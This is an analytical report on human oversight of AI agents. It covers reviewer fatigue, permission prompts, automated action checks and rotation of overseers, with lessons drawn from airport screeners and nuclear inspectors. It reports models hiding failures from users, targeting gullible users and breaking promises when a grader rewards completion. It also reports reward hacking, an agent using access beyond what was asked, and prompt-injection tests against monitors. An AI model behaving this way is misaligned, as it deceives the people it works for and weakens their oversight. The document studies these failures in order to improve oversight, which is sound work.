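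Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company released it anyway because its automated tests looked good and users in a small trial liked it. So training partly on approval contributed to a worse model, and approval from more users then helped get it released. But the users weren't necessarily tired or careless, and the fault was obvious enough for OpenAI to notice within days.

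### When a model can tell its raters apart

A few careless overseers among many wouldn't change the average incentive much. Suppose that 90% of overseers catch 60% of disguised failures and the other 10% catch only 20%. The average catch rate is 56%, so with a penalty of k = 1, disguising failures from all overseers would lower the model's expected reward. But disguising them only from the careless 10% would raise it, if the model could recognise those overseers.

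*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) reports this kind of targeting in training with simulated users. In a setting resembling therapy, only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, and the model learned to give it to those users while behaving properly with nearly everyone else. In another setting, users couldn't see that a booking had failed and reacted badly when told, so the model learned to hide the failure, as the derivation predicts for a very low d.

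Other language models played the users, so these results don't show how often real people would reward such behaviour. Williams and colleagues also point out that a model usually knows nothing about the paid rater who will score its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. Raters who talk with the model themselves are the exception. They include most of the people on Anthropic's feedback platforms and programmers who spend all day with a coding agent.

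### Models that side with their grader

Besides learning to disguise failures, a model might learn the more general habit of working out what its grader rewards and doing it. Researchers call this reward-seeking. A reward-seeking model behaves just like a well-intentioned one as long as the grader rewards what the developer intended.

To tell the two apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues changed what a model believed about its grader (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026). They trained copies of OpenAI's o3 on invented documents. For one copy, the documents described an automated grader that rewarded finishing the task at all costs and company leaders who wanted honesty. For another, they described the reverse. Both copies then did a coding task that they could finish only by using a tool they had to promise a supervisor not to use.

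A version of o3 from late in its training broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The gap also grew across 14 coding tests in which the grader and another authority, such as users, preferred different but equally good styles of code.

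These versions of o3 had no safety training, and the evidence comes from a single training run and mostly short coding tasks. The trend may well be more general, since doing what the grader rewards earns a high score in almost any task. *Physics of RL*, which analyses a toy mathematical model, similarly suggests that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely.

Højmark and colleagues' result suggests that a reward-seeking model's honesty could depend on whether it expects honesty to be rewarded. If months of careless approvals taught such a model that overseers rarely catch a disguised failure, it might also disguise failures on tasks it had never seen in training. Their grader was a program, though, so the result doesn't show that models exploit tired people.

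### Would AI graders break the loop?

Much of the feedback in training now comes from AI graders. They don't get bored, but a grader that learns from people's ratings will also learn their mistakes. For their programming task, Wen and colleagues built an automated grader to imitate how their evaluators checked code. Its verdicts correlated with the evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, nearly as high as the evaluators' correlation with each other (0.63). The evaluators' verdicts correlated with the code's true correctness at only 0.49.

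Collecting more ratings wouldn't stop careless approvals from rewarding disguised failures. If people catch 20% of disguised failures, a grader that perfectly learns their average behaviour will give sound work a score of 100%, disguised failures 80% and admitted failures zero. Sound work still scores highest, but disguising a failure scores better than admitting it.

Using an AI grader that follows written instructions can make training less dependent on tired raters, but the model still has an incentive to exploit whatever the grader misses. Williams and colleagues used such a grader to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often reduced the harm, but in the booking task the model stopped lying about its failures and learned subtler manipulation instead. Mitchell and colleagues add that relying on AI feedback gives people less chance to correct the model when they are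 alert.

### Auditing approvals and checking outcomes

Mitchell and colleagues would accept training on approvals if developers audited the approvals against independent measures of how well people were overseeing. Removing the bad approvals that an audit finds would achieve little on its own. If overseers catch 20% of disguised failures and perfect auditors recheck a random tenth of the approvals, the share of disguised failures that earn approval falls only from 80% to 72%. In the example above, this reduces the gain from disguise from 16 points to 14.4.

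It would be better to use the audit to estimate how many faults each overseer catches, then train mainly on approvals from those who catch the most. If these overseers catch 60% of faults, the gain falls to 8 points.

Mitchell and colleagues also propose tracking whether an agent's style changes, for instance by becoming more confident or easier to skim, as its overseer shows signs of fatigue. They present this as a new idea and don't report having tried it. Such tracking would help show whether a model was adapting to tired people, but it is also a form of workplace surveillance.

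Outcome checks go further because they reward what the work achieved rather than how it looked. Wen and colleagues found that when models trained on true correctness were wrong, they misled people far less often. Cursor's measures include whether an agent's edits stay in the code, and Jackson and colleagues argue that people trying to get real work done are harder to fool than a simulated test. Composer still learned to exploit two quirks in how Cursor calculated its reward to avoid bad scores on difficult tasks, though Cursor found and fixed both. An edit with an unnoticed defect may also stay in the code for months, and Cursor's measure of whether edits stay would count it as a success.

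Even a perfect check on outcomes can teach a model to agree with people who are wrong. Soubki and colleagues trained a small model on multiple-choice arithmetic questions that each included a hint from the user, and they rewarded only correct answers. When the hints were right at least half the time during training, the model later followed almost every wrong hint in tests, because agreeing with the user had been a good way to be correct. An agent whose overseers are usually right might similarly learn to agree with them, even when they wrongly think its work is sound.

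### Would better alignment make the overseer's state irrelevant?

One objection is that this matters only while models are badly aligned. It's true that a model that reliably admitted its failures wouldn't exploit a tired overseer, however much it stood to gain, and would make overseers' work much easier. But Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has yet shown that alignment can remove the need for oversight, and that people's ratings are a poor guide to whether oversight is working.

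A stronger reason for doubt is that developers have to align the model and then confirm that they have. If they train on careless approvals, they reward the model for disguise while trying to teach it honesty. Williams and colleagues mixed safety data into the training, but in the therapy setting this did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when safety data made up as much as 75% of the total. It did improve scores on standard safety tests, so a developer relying on those tests might have thought the problem was solved.

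Højmark and colleagues' late version of o3 would have caused a similar problem. It kept its promise 91% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, and a developer who saw only that result could easily have called it honest. Better alignment would reduce the harm a careless overseer can do, but until developers can confirm alignment without relying on people's judgement, they still need overseers who notice when something is wrong.

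## How long should people review, and what should they be asked to approve?

An employer who needs overseers to notice faults can limit how long they review without a break, or cut the number of things they have to approve. Airports and air traffic control centres already limit time at the screen, so most of the evidence on breaks comes from their staff. The evidence on approvals comes mainly from programmers who use Claude Code.

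### Twenty minutes at the X-ray screen

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015) normally limits people who screen cabin baggage to reviewing X-ray images continuously for 20 minutes, after which they must stop for at least 10. They can spend those 10 minutes on other work, such as searching bags by hand.

*Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023) traces the limit, on the word of an airport security expert, to vigilance experiments like Mackworth's rather than to research on X-ray images. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (Buser, 2023) describes a laboratory test of the rule, in which 71 professional screeners reviewed images for an hour, either with a 10-minute break after every 20 minutes or straight through. Neither group got worse at detecting threats, and the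 breaks made no difference to how many they found, but the screeners who had no breaks reported more distress.

When only one bag in eight contained a threat, both groups became more reluctant to report one after the first 20 minutes. This fits the idea that people adjust as they learn how rare threats are, and a short rest wouldn't undo that adjustment. Buser and colleagues also cite an experiment by Chavaillaz and colleagues (2019), in which novices did equally well with 10-minute breaks, 5-minute breaks or breaks whenever they liked.

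Buser and colleagues then spent four months testing longer sessions at an international airport. They let 22 screeners work for up to an hour, while 19 others kept to about 20 minutes. The airport's software measured detection by inserting pictures of fake threats into images of real bags. The first group averaged 35 minutes a session and caught 85.5% of the fake threats, compared with 85.7% for the others. With so few screeners, the study could have missed a real difference of about four points.

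Within the longer sessions, the hit rate fell over time only when screeners reviewed many images a minute. Meuter and Lacherez (2016) had already found this pattern in another set of airport data. When screeners reviewed more than 5.4 images a minute, they caught 94% of fake threats at first, 92% after 20 minutes and 87% after 30, so their miss rate more than doubled.

Buser and colleagues suggest that regulators consider a limit of 30 or 40 minutes. On average, their screeners said 32 minutes was ideal and it became hard to continue after 39. But these screeners could stop whenever they felt tired, so the study can't show how a compulsory hour would affect them. Differences between screeners also explained far more of the variation in hit rates than time spent screening, pace and time of day combined.

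In Mackworth's experiment, a half-hour break restored detection completely. But X-ray screening is probably a better comparison for overseeing AI, because a bag or a permission prompt stays on the screen until the reviewer responds, while a skip of Mackworth's clock hand is over in a second. The X-ray results suggest that at a moderate pace, breaks will make reviewers more comfortable but may not help them catch more.

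### Two hours in the control room

Air traffic controllers work for longer at a stretch. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *CAA Decision to amend AMC and GM for UK Reg (EU) 2017/373* (2021) accepts rosters with up to two hours between breaks, or four where traffic is light and intermittent. Controllers should get a break of at least 30 minutes for every two hours, and those who start before 6 a.m. should work no more than 90 minutes at a time. These figures are one accepted way of complying with the law. According to EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, EU rules require each air traffic provider to set its own maximum.

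Error records once suggested that breaks might be risky. Bailey, Pounds and Scarborough (2008) noted in *En Route Operational Errors* that American air traffic controllers let aircraft get too close more often in their first ten minutes at a position than in any later ten-minute period. A controller who takes over from a colleague has to build up a mental picture of the traffic, so the handover was an obvious possible cause.

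However, every stint has a first ten minutes and few last two hours, so a raw count of errors makes the start look more dangerous than it is. Bailey (2012), in *Analysis of En Route Operational Errors*, corrected for this with records of 1.4 million stints at six centres, during which controllers made 290 errors. Pooling the figures by hour gives about 3.6 errors per 100,000 ten-minute periods in the first hour and 4.0 in the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The risk didn't clearly rise over two hours, though supervisors may have kept people on longest when traffic was light, which would hide a rise. An employer who studies when reviewers miss faults needs to make the same correction.

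### Late in the day

Breaks within a session may matter less than where a review falls in the working day. Ibanez and Toffel (2017), in *Assessing the Quality of Quality Assessment*, analysed thousands of food safety inspections of restaurants and similar businesses. Inspectors cited 3.15% fewer violations with each successive inspection in a day. If that decline compounds, an inspector's fifth visit of the day would produce about 12% fewer citations than the first. Ibanez and Toffel found that the decline wasn't explained by inspectors leaving the cleaner places until last.

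Inspectors also cited 5.07% fewer violations when a visit risked keeping them at work beyond their usual hours. They may have overlooked problems because writing them up would delay going home, rather than because they were tired. Managers could remove that motive by letting people finish a review the next morning, but a rest break wouldn't remove it.

These inspectors did the job for a living, and their decisions had real consequences, so the study is closer to professional oversight than most laboratory work is. Because it counts only citations, we can't tell whether inspectors missed serious violations late in the day or just stopped recording trivial ones. The effects are also small compared with the misses in Anthropic's permission-prompt study.

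Inspectors also cited 1.51% more violations at a business for each extra violation they had cited at the previous one. *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, the published version of the paper, adds that inspectors became stricter after visiting a business whose record was getting worse. If reviewers of AI work respond similarly, a run of clean outputs could make them more lenient towards the next one, even if it comes from a different model.

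### Too many prompts

In the permission-prompt study, the decline over a session accounted for only about 4% of testers' misses, so breaks would have prevented few of them even if they had worked perfectly. The number of prompts may cause more misses than the length of the session. Hospitals have a similar problem with software that warns doctors about drug interactions and other risks. Many of the warnings don't matter for the patient, and doctors learn to dismiss them without reading them, which researchers call alert fatigue.

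Users of Claude Code can turn off the approval prompts. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. Many of these rules, such as one that allows any Python program, permit almost anything in practice. Sixty-two percent of users had at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. A company that adds prompts to make its agent safer may therefore end up with less human review.

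### Plans and commands

Users reject only 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans Claude presents. Anthropic thinks people scrutinise plans more. That is likely, because a plan arrives before the work starts and is written in ordinary language, and a user who cares about the result has a reason to read it.

But plans may also deserve more objections than commands do. Claude often writes a plan before the user has specified exactly what they want, and they may reject it just to add a detail. Once the user has agreed to a plan, most commands follow from it. If 39% of plans and 3% of commands needed changing, a perfectly attentive user would produce the same figures.

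The two percentages also count different things. A plan covers a whole task, while a prompt covers one step. If a user rejects each prompt with a 3% chance, independently of the others, the chance of rejecting at least one out of *n* prompts is

1 − 0.97ⁿ

If rejections were independent, users would object to at least one command in 39% of tasks with 16 prompts, which is about as often as they object to plans. Rejections probably cluster in the tasks that go badly, so it would take more than 16 prompts to reach 39%, but some tasks have many more.

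The rejection rates alone don't show whether people would notice a dangerous step in a plan that otherwise did what they wanted. To find out whether people scrutinise plans more closely than commands, a developer could put the same fault in the plan for some users and in a command for others, then compare how many catch it.

Some dangers don't appear in the plan a person approves. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report based partly on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, describes a "goal-plan-execution gap", in which an agent's actions drift away from what the user asked for. In an example from Anthropic's own offices, Claude tried to upload a report to an internal drive and, when this failed, tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. A user could have approved a plan to upload the report without any hint of this. In another case, someone asked for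 read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control. Approving plans is a good use of people's attention, but something still has to check the agent's actions.

### Letting a second model approve the routine steps

Anthropic's answer is auto mode, in which a second model reviews each action, allowing safe ones and trying to block those that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. When an action is blocked, Claude usually looks for a safer way to do the job or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on individual and Team plans from 14 August 2026, though large companies still had to opt in.

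To compare the two modes in real use, Anthropic took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how harmful each session's actions were and how explicitly the user had asked for them. An action counted as seriously harmful if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

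This evidence is useful because it comes from real projects, where users had something to lose. But Anthropic didn't assign users to the two modes at random, and people may choose different modes for different kinds of work. The sessions also came only from users who let Anthropic use their data for training and analysis.

The percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose that Anthropic's systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of automatic ones. Serious harm would then appear in about 6.3 of every 10,000 sessions under manual approval and 7.2 in auto mode. Auto mode comes out worse whenever the systems flag automatic sessions more than about 2.6 times as often as manual ones. The grader might also miss the same kinds of harm as the model that checks the actions, in which case it would undercount the harm in auto mode.

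"Manual approval" doesn't mean that a person looked at every command, either, because many users had written broad rules to skip the prompts. The comparison is therefore with manual approval as people actually use it. That is the right comparison for choosing a default, but like the tester study, it leaves out careful reviewers.

Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the check by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. The check missed 12% of the attacks at first, and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it in response. In a separate test by Trajectory Labs, attackers hid malicious instructions in material that the agent would read. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against the newest Claude models without the check, so the models' own resistance explains most of this result.

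### What people stop seeing

When a model takes over the approvals, people see fewer of the agent's actions. Passi and Singh argue that a person can intervene usefully only if they understand what the system can do, can see what it is doing and can control it, so a pause button doesn't help someone who doesn't know when to press it. They also warn that employers may blame users for failures that those users had no real chance to prevent. They think designers should slow agents down at chosen points so that people can inspect the work before a small error spreads.

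Programmers who stop approving commands lose something if they used to read them, but very little if they approved them by reflex. Anthropic still advises users to review Claude's actions themselves when making high-stakes changes to live systems, and people who have stopped reading ordinary commands may be less prepared to do that.

An automated check could also give people a better mix of cases to review. In Anthropic's tests, one such check blocked 89% of dangerous commands and wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. The table applies those rates to a hypothetical 10,000 commands, 10 of which are dangerous.

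| | Sound commands | Dangerous commands | Share that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| All commands | 9,990 | 10 | 0.1% |
| Blocked by the check | 40 | 9 | 18% |
| Let through | 9,950 | 1 | 0.01% |

A reviewer who looked only at the blocked commands would have about 49 to read instead of 10,000, and nearly a fifth of those 49 would be dangerous. Since people are better at spotting targets when targets are common, the reviewer would probably do much better than someone who answers every prompt. They would also get regular practice in recognising real faults.

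The weakness of the bottom row is that the reviewer sees the check's false alarms but never what it misses, so their trust in the check can gradually grow, just as trust in the agent can. Reading a random sample of the commands the check let through would help the reviewer stay familiar with the agent's work, but a sample of 50 would have only about a 0.5% chance of including the one dangerous command. The reviewer therefore has to trust the check, which is a second model and may make some of the same mistakes as the agent.

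People may not be able to approve every action taken by a large team of agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) includes "oversight that saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the failures it examines. In such systems, people have to choose which actions to review, and one way is to use an automated check.

### A working day for people who review AI output

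Employers should reduce the number of routine approvals before they consider how long people should review. People could approve the plan at the start and any action that is irreversible or affects a live system, while an automated check handles the rest. The check should block some actions outright, without letting anyone approve them with a click. Anthropic's check, for example, is designed never to allow Claude to send a user's code or secrets to an outside party. A user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

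Reviewers also need enough time for each item, since screeners' hit rates fell during a session only when they worked fast. Managers should schedule the riskiest reviews early in the day and avoid starting one just before people go home. Breaks are worth offering because they are easy to provide and reduce distress, even if they don't raise the hit rate.

None of these studies tested a time limit on people who review AI work. An employer who wants a starting figure could use the 30 to 40 minutes that Buser and colleagues suggest, but reading code is very different from screening bags, so the right figure could be much higher or lower. A better way to find it would be to randomly assign reviewers to sessions of, say, 30, 60 or 120 minutes, plant known faults at random points, and compare how often reviewers catch the faults and how often they raise false alarms.

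Researchers who read flagged transcripts would probably benefit less from these changes, because they already work from a short list and can usually stop when they are tired.

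## Does rotating overseers keep them independent?

Rotation means moving overseers between tasks, models or teams on a schedule, so that they stop working with a model before they come to trust it too much. A break lets a tired reviewer recover, but it won't undo trust that has built up over months. Governments and companies have long argued about rotating the people who inspect factories and nuclear plants. Those inspectors deal with other people, so their experience is only a rough guide to what happens when someone supervises a model.

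### How regulators come to side with an industry

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971, in the classic account of regulatory capture, that industries seek out regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A chapter in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013) describes some of the incentives for regulators. The public mostly ignores their work, so regulated firms are their main audience, and many of the best jobs open to them are in the industry. A model can't offer its overseer a job, but the company that sells it can, and often already employs the overseer. Moving the overseer to another of the company's models won't relieve that pressure, because it comes from the company.

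The legal scholar James Kwak describes a kind of influence that relies less on material rewards in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014). According to ProMarket, Kwak argued that the financial sector won over US agencies before the 2008 crisis partly by "convincing them that financial deregulation was in the public interest". In this account, regulators are more likely to adopt a position when it comes from people they see as part of their own group, people of higher status, or people they know socially.

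A case at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) shows how hard it is to tell capture from ordinary persuasion. In August 2019, industry representatives met NRC managers informally and asked them to halt a series of experiments on dangerous electrical faults. A manager, who may have been sincerely convinced, agreed that the test procedures were inadequate and stopped the experiments that day. The NRC later ran them under essentially the same procedures, duplicating about $377,000 in costs, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General (2025).

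In Kwak's account, status probably applies best to a model, because a model has more knowledge than its overseer about many subjects and its answers are usually right. Social relationships could matter too, since people become attached to chatbots. Group identity seems to apply less well, though a programmer may come to see an agent as part of the team, and a company's staff may take pride in its model.

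Exposure to these influences doesn't prove that anyone has given in to them. Another ProMarket article finds the conditions for all three in US competition policy. It finds somewhat less risk in the EU, partly because private practitioners rarely move into senior public posts there. The article doesn't measure whether officials' decisions changed.

Regulators also can't avoid the firms they regulate. The CFA Institute's *Corrupt or Collaborative* notes that financial firms have more information than their regulators, so the regulators have to deal with them constantly. An overseer who needs a model to explain the model's work is in a similar position.

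### Familiar inspectors report fewer faults

*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 audits of working conditions at 5,819 factories in 66 countries. One large company carried out the audits, and brands mostly chose which of their suppliers it audited. Teams that included someone who had audited the factory before reported 4% fewer violations, or about 6.2 instead of 6.5.

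The researchers compared audits of the same factory and allowed for factories' tendency to improve between audits. The managers who assigned auditors said they chose them by language, availability and the need for a qualified leader, so they probably weren't sending returning auditors to factories that had just improved. The study can't show why returning auditors reported less. They may have grown friendly with the factory's managers, or kept looking at the problems they already knew about.

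Restaurant inspections show a larger gap. In *A Tale of Repetition*, Jin and Lee (2018) found that in Florida from 2003 to 2010, inspectors new to a restaurant reported 27% more violations than returning ones, partly because restaurants learn what their usual inspector cares about and concentrate on that. After adjusting for differences between inspectors' standards, they found that a new inspector reported 13–18% more violations than the previous inspector had on a second visit. They think the newcomer paid closer attention. In an earlier version of the study, Jin and Lee (2014) found that the gap was wider when the previous inspector had visited more often, as one would expect if familiarity were the cause.

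Jin and Lee ruled out regulatory capture as an explanation. But an inspector can become less careful in a familiar kitchen without favouring its owner. If the inspector stays less careful, and the kitchen's record doesn't justify it, the change resembles the mildest degree of capture in an overseer.

A model might also adapt to its usual overseer, as the restaurants did. If it remembers that person, it could learn which faults they notice, and an overseer with different habits might then find the faults they miss. This is only an inference from restaurants, but models trained with simulated users have learned to treat gullible users differently from others.

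A checklist may provide some of the benefits of a new overseer without rotating anyone. Jin and Lee (2013), in *Inspection Technology, Detection and Compliance*, found that Florida inspectors detected 11% more violations after the state gave them a handheld device that reminded them of 1,000 possible ones. A checklist could stop an overseer from checking only the usual things, though it can't help with a fault that nobody has thought of.

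More reported violations don't necessarily mean better judgement. Short and colleagues cite research suggesting that new inspectors tend to "nit-pick" because they don't know enough to judge which violations matter. Neither the factory study nor the restaurant studies had an independent record of what was wrong, so they can't show whether newcomers were better at telling real problems from harmless ones (higher sensitivity) or just objected on weaker evidence (a lower criterion). A lower criterion could still help if returning inspectors had become too lenient, but it would also produce more false alarms.

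### What newcomers miss

Experience in the job improves detection, even though familiarity with one site seems to reduce it. In the factory audits, teams reported more violations the longer their longest-serving member had worked at the auditing company, with the effect levelling off at around nine years. The estimates imply that a team whose longest-serving member had five years' experience would report about 20% more violations than one whose longest-serving member had one year. The difference associated with a returning auditor was only 4%.

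Better-trained teams also reported more violations. A team whose best-trained member had taken nine of the company's courses reported about one more violation than a team whose best-trained member had taken two. So an employer who replaced experienced auditors with novices to get a fresh view would probably find fewer problems. Moving experienced auditors between sites would work better.

Even experienced people need time to learn a complicated site, and familiarity made the NRC's resident inspectors better at part of their job. The NRC has stationed these inspectors full-time at nuclear plants since 1978. They told the US General Accounting Office that they needed one to two years to feel comfortable at a plant, according to its 1983 report *NRC Needs Alternative To Mandatory Relocation*. Some said that after a couple of years, faults that had looked isolated began to form patterns, which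 led them to deeper problems.

Compulsory moves can also drive people out. When the NRC began posting its regional inspectors to plants, it lost 17% of its reactor inspectors in a year, up from 3.5% the year before. Most of those who left had been told to move or expected to be. Their replacements needed 18 to 24 months of training. GAO thought that forcing resident inspectors to change plants every five years might also make some leave, because each move would cost them an average of $7,700.

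### Fifty years of limits at nuclear plants

The NRC has repeatedly changed how long an inspector may stay at one plant. The table draws on a history in *Discussion of Resident Inspector Demographics and the Balance Between Expertise and Objectivity* (Callan, 1997), written by the agency's then executive director, and on the 2025 decision in *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2025). The last column shows the share of a full posting that an inspector would spend learning the plant if that took one to two years.

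| Date | Longest posting | Main reason for the rule | Share spent learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 1980 | 3 years | Objectivity | 33–67% |
| 1981 | 5 years | High turnover | 20–40% |
| 1984 | No fixed limit | GAO's advice | – |
| 1988 | 5 years | Objectivity and a fresh view | 20–40% |
| From 1998 | 7 years | A trial that would save relocation costs | 14–29% |
| 2025 | 10 years | Posts were hard to fill | 10–20% |

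The NRC has lengthened the limit mostly because of money and staffing, and there is little sign that it measured the effect on inspectors' judgement. Callan wrote that the five-year limit appeared to have helped inspectors stay objective, but gave no figures. Many inspectors were leaving long before the limit anyway. In November 1997, ordinary residents had been at their current plant for an average of 1.4 years and senior residents for 2.1. In fiscal year 1997, 22% of residents left the programme, double the share three years earlier.

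NRC commissioners extended the limit to ten years in 2025. Hanson voted for the change, and *Commissioner Hanson's Comments on SECY-25-0042* (Hanson, 2025) discusses the difficulty of filling posts but not the risk to objectivity. Safford records that the commissioners asked staff to assess later whether this and other changes had helped recruitment and retention. That assessment alone won't show whether inspectors become more lenient in years eight to ten.

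Other agencies have mostly decided that rotation isn't worth the trouble. NRC's *Benchmarking* reports that the US Department of Energy sets no limit for its representatives at nuclear facilities, and most stay at one facility for their whole career. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board dropped its limit in 2022 after deciding that keeping posts filled mattered more than any concern about objectivity. None of the agencies was worried about its employees' objectivity, but this is weak evidence that the employees are objective, because captured inspectors and lenient agencies would probably also report no problem. GAO reported in 1983 that the NRC had also found no significant problem with its inspectors' objectivity, but noted that the NRC's ways of testing it were limited.

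Guidance from the NRC (2026) also tells residents to spend at least a week each year inspecting another site to enhance their objectivity. Residents whom GAO interviewed liked the idea of temporary visits. One said that a cleanliness inspection depends on what counts as clean, which is easier to judge after seeing other plants. These visits are easy to skip during staff shortages. The NRC's measure of objectivity through diverse experience was rated red for 2025. In *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activities in Calendar Year 2025*, Aird (2026) blames the rating on that year's government shutdown.

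### How often to rotate

If newcomers miss more at first and familiar overseers gradually miss more later, both very short and very long postings will do badly. Suppose that inexperience costs each new overseer a total of C, measured in percentage points of hit rate multiplied by months. Suppose too that familiarity lowers the hit rate by a further r points every month. Over a posting of T months, the average loss is

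C/T + rT/2

which is smallest when

T = √(2C/r)

For example, if a newcomer catches 20 percentage points fewer faults for the first three months, C is 60. If familiarity lowers the catch rate by one point a month, the best posting lasts about 11 months and the average loss is 11 points. Rotating people every three months would raise the average loss to 21.5 points, slightly more than the 19.7 points from leaving them in place for three years. If familiarity lowers the catch rate by only a tenth of a point a month, the best posting lasts almost three years.

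These numbers are invented, and the formula assumes that a move completely removes the effect of familiarity. But the formula helps explain why the same rule might not suit every overseer. Someone who approves simple commands can learn the job quickly and could move often, but someone who searches transcripts for sabotage may need months to learn what normal behaviour looks like, and with frequent moves would spend much of their time learning.

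### Who assigns, pays and rechecks the inspector

Rotation may achieve little if the new inspector has the same reason to be lenient. In 2002, three former chairmen of the US Securities and Exchange Commission supported mandatory rotation of company auditors, but it didn't become law. If only the individual auditor rotates, the audit firm still has an interest in keeping its client. Even rotating the firm may not help if the client can choose the next one.

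The Indian state of Gujarat has required its more heavily polluting plants to submit yearly environmental audits since 1996, and no private audit firm may audit the same plant more than three years in a row. But the plants choose and pay their auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found, by checking plants under this system, that 29% of audits falsely reported pollution below the legal limit. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, well below the cost of doing one properly, so some auditors probably didn't take all the measurements.

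Duflo and colleagues worked with the state regulator to test a different system at 473 plants. They randomly chose about half of the plants to use it for two years. The researchers assigned auditors to these plants at random and paid the auditors a fixed rate of 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to recheck a random 20% of the auditors' readings. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings had been close to the colleges'.

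Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant was within the limit. The plants then cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, presumably because they expected the regulator to find out how much they emitted. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they too were less likely to file false reports under the new one. The new system therefore seems to have changed how auditors reported, rather than just attracting more honest ones.

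The experiment tested all of these changes together, so it can't show which mattered most. Random assignment also gave some plants an unfamiliar auditor, whose fresh view might explain part of the improvement. But that improvement was 80%, far more than the 4% or 13–18% differences associated with familiarity. The comparison with AI oversight is rough because the Gujarat auditors were often falsifying results, while most lenient overseers of AI are probably careless or too trusting. Changing the overseers' incentives might therefore help less.

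In the factory audits, auditors also reported 8% fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid than when the buyer did, twice the difference associated with a returning auditor. A programmer who benefits from shipping an agent's code is in roughly the same position as an auditor paid by the factory. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that nobody who benefits from a model's output should approve it.

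An AI company could copy much of the Gujarat design. Someone outside the product team could randomly assign overseers to outputs, pay them the same whether they approve or reject, and have another person recheck a random fifth of their decisions. If an overseer wrongly approves ten outputs, there is an 89% chance that the recheck will include at least one of them. The recheck only works if the second person can spot what the first one missed.

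### Supervision by an outsider

Psychotherapists have a different kind of outside check, clinical supervision, in which they regularly discuss their cases with another clinician who looks for gradual changes in how they work. Williams, Zannone and Mateen (2026), in *Alignment Plausibility*, argue that even the most capable therapists need this, because ability can't replace someone else's observation and judgement. They want similar supervision of AI models that give mental health support, so that somebody follows how conversations develop over weeks and steps in before a problem becomes entrenched.

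The same idea could apply to the people who oversee models, though Williams and colleagues don't propose this, and they argue by analogy without giving evidence that supervision improves results. A supervisor could meet a red-teamer once a month to go through a sample of transcripts, including some the red-teamer had judged harmless. The supervisor should read the transcripts before hearing the red-teamer's account, which might otherwise sway their judgment. Unlike rotation, this keeps an experienced red-teamer in the job.

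An old NRC manual, reprinted in GAO's report, lists signs that an inspector has lost objectivity, including accepting a plant operator's information without checking it, reacting protectively when the NRC criticised the operator, and leaving valid safety concerns out of reports. The NRC told supervisors to look for patterns instead of isolated events, and not to worry if an inspector said "we" or "my". An AI overseer's supervisor could look for similar signs, such as repeatedly explaining away a model's faults or objecting to every new restriction on it. But an overseer who knows the model well might do the same things and be right, so the supervisor would have to examine the evidence in each case.

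GAO also suggested giving each inspector a new supervisor every three years. Changing the supervisor loses less knowledge than moving the inspector, and it makes a supervisor less likely to get used to one inspector's excuses.

### What would count as a fresh overseer of AI?

Copies of the same model differ less than inspectors' workplaces do, so moving an overseer to another team that uses the same model will barely change their exposure to it. A similar case arose at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). A former resident inspector at one nuclear plant spent several years as an NRC engineer on matters involving the plant's operator, then became resident inspector at a neighbouring plant with the same operator. The NRC's Office of the Inspector General didn't find that the posting broke the agency's policy on objectivity, but it did find the agency's guidance inconsistent. One manual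 limited resident inspectors to seven years, while a 2024 revision of another allowed several postings to the same plant.

Mitchell and colleagues propose moving people between tasks, or between versions of a task with and without AI, but don't report testing either. The table compares some possible moves, using inferences from the studies of inspectors and from how these models work.

| Where the overseer moves | What changes | What probably stays the same |
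|---|---|---|
| Another copy of the same model | The task and colleagues | Trust in the model and familiarity with its style |
| A model from another company | The model's style and some of its faults | Trust in AI generally |
| Work without AI | Daily contact with any model | Trust in the old model, if the move is short |
| A colleague's transcripts | The overseer has no part in the conversation | Familiarity with the model's style |

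Moving overseers to work without AI separates them most completely from the model and may also help them keep their skills, but it takes them away from oversight. Moving them to another company's model keeps them reviewing, though they may have to learn its faults from the beginning, and models from different companies make many of the same mistakes. Having them read a colleague's transcripts is probably the easiest option to start, since a team could do it for a few hours a week without changing anyone's job. The reader hasn't spent hours being helped or flattered in that conversation, and usually doesn't need the task finished.

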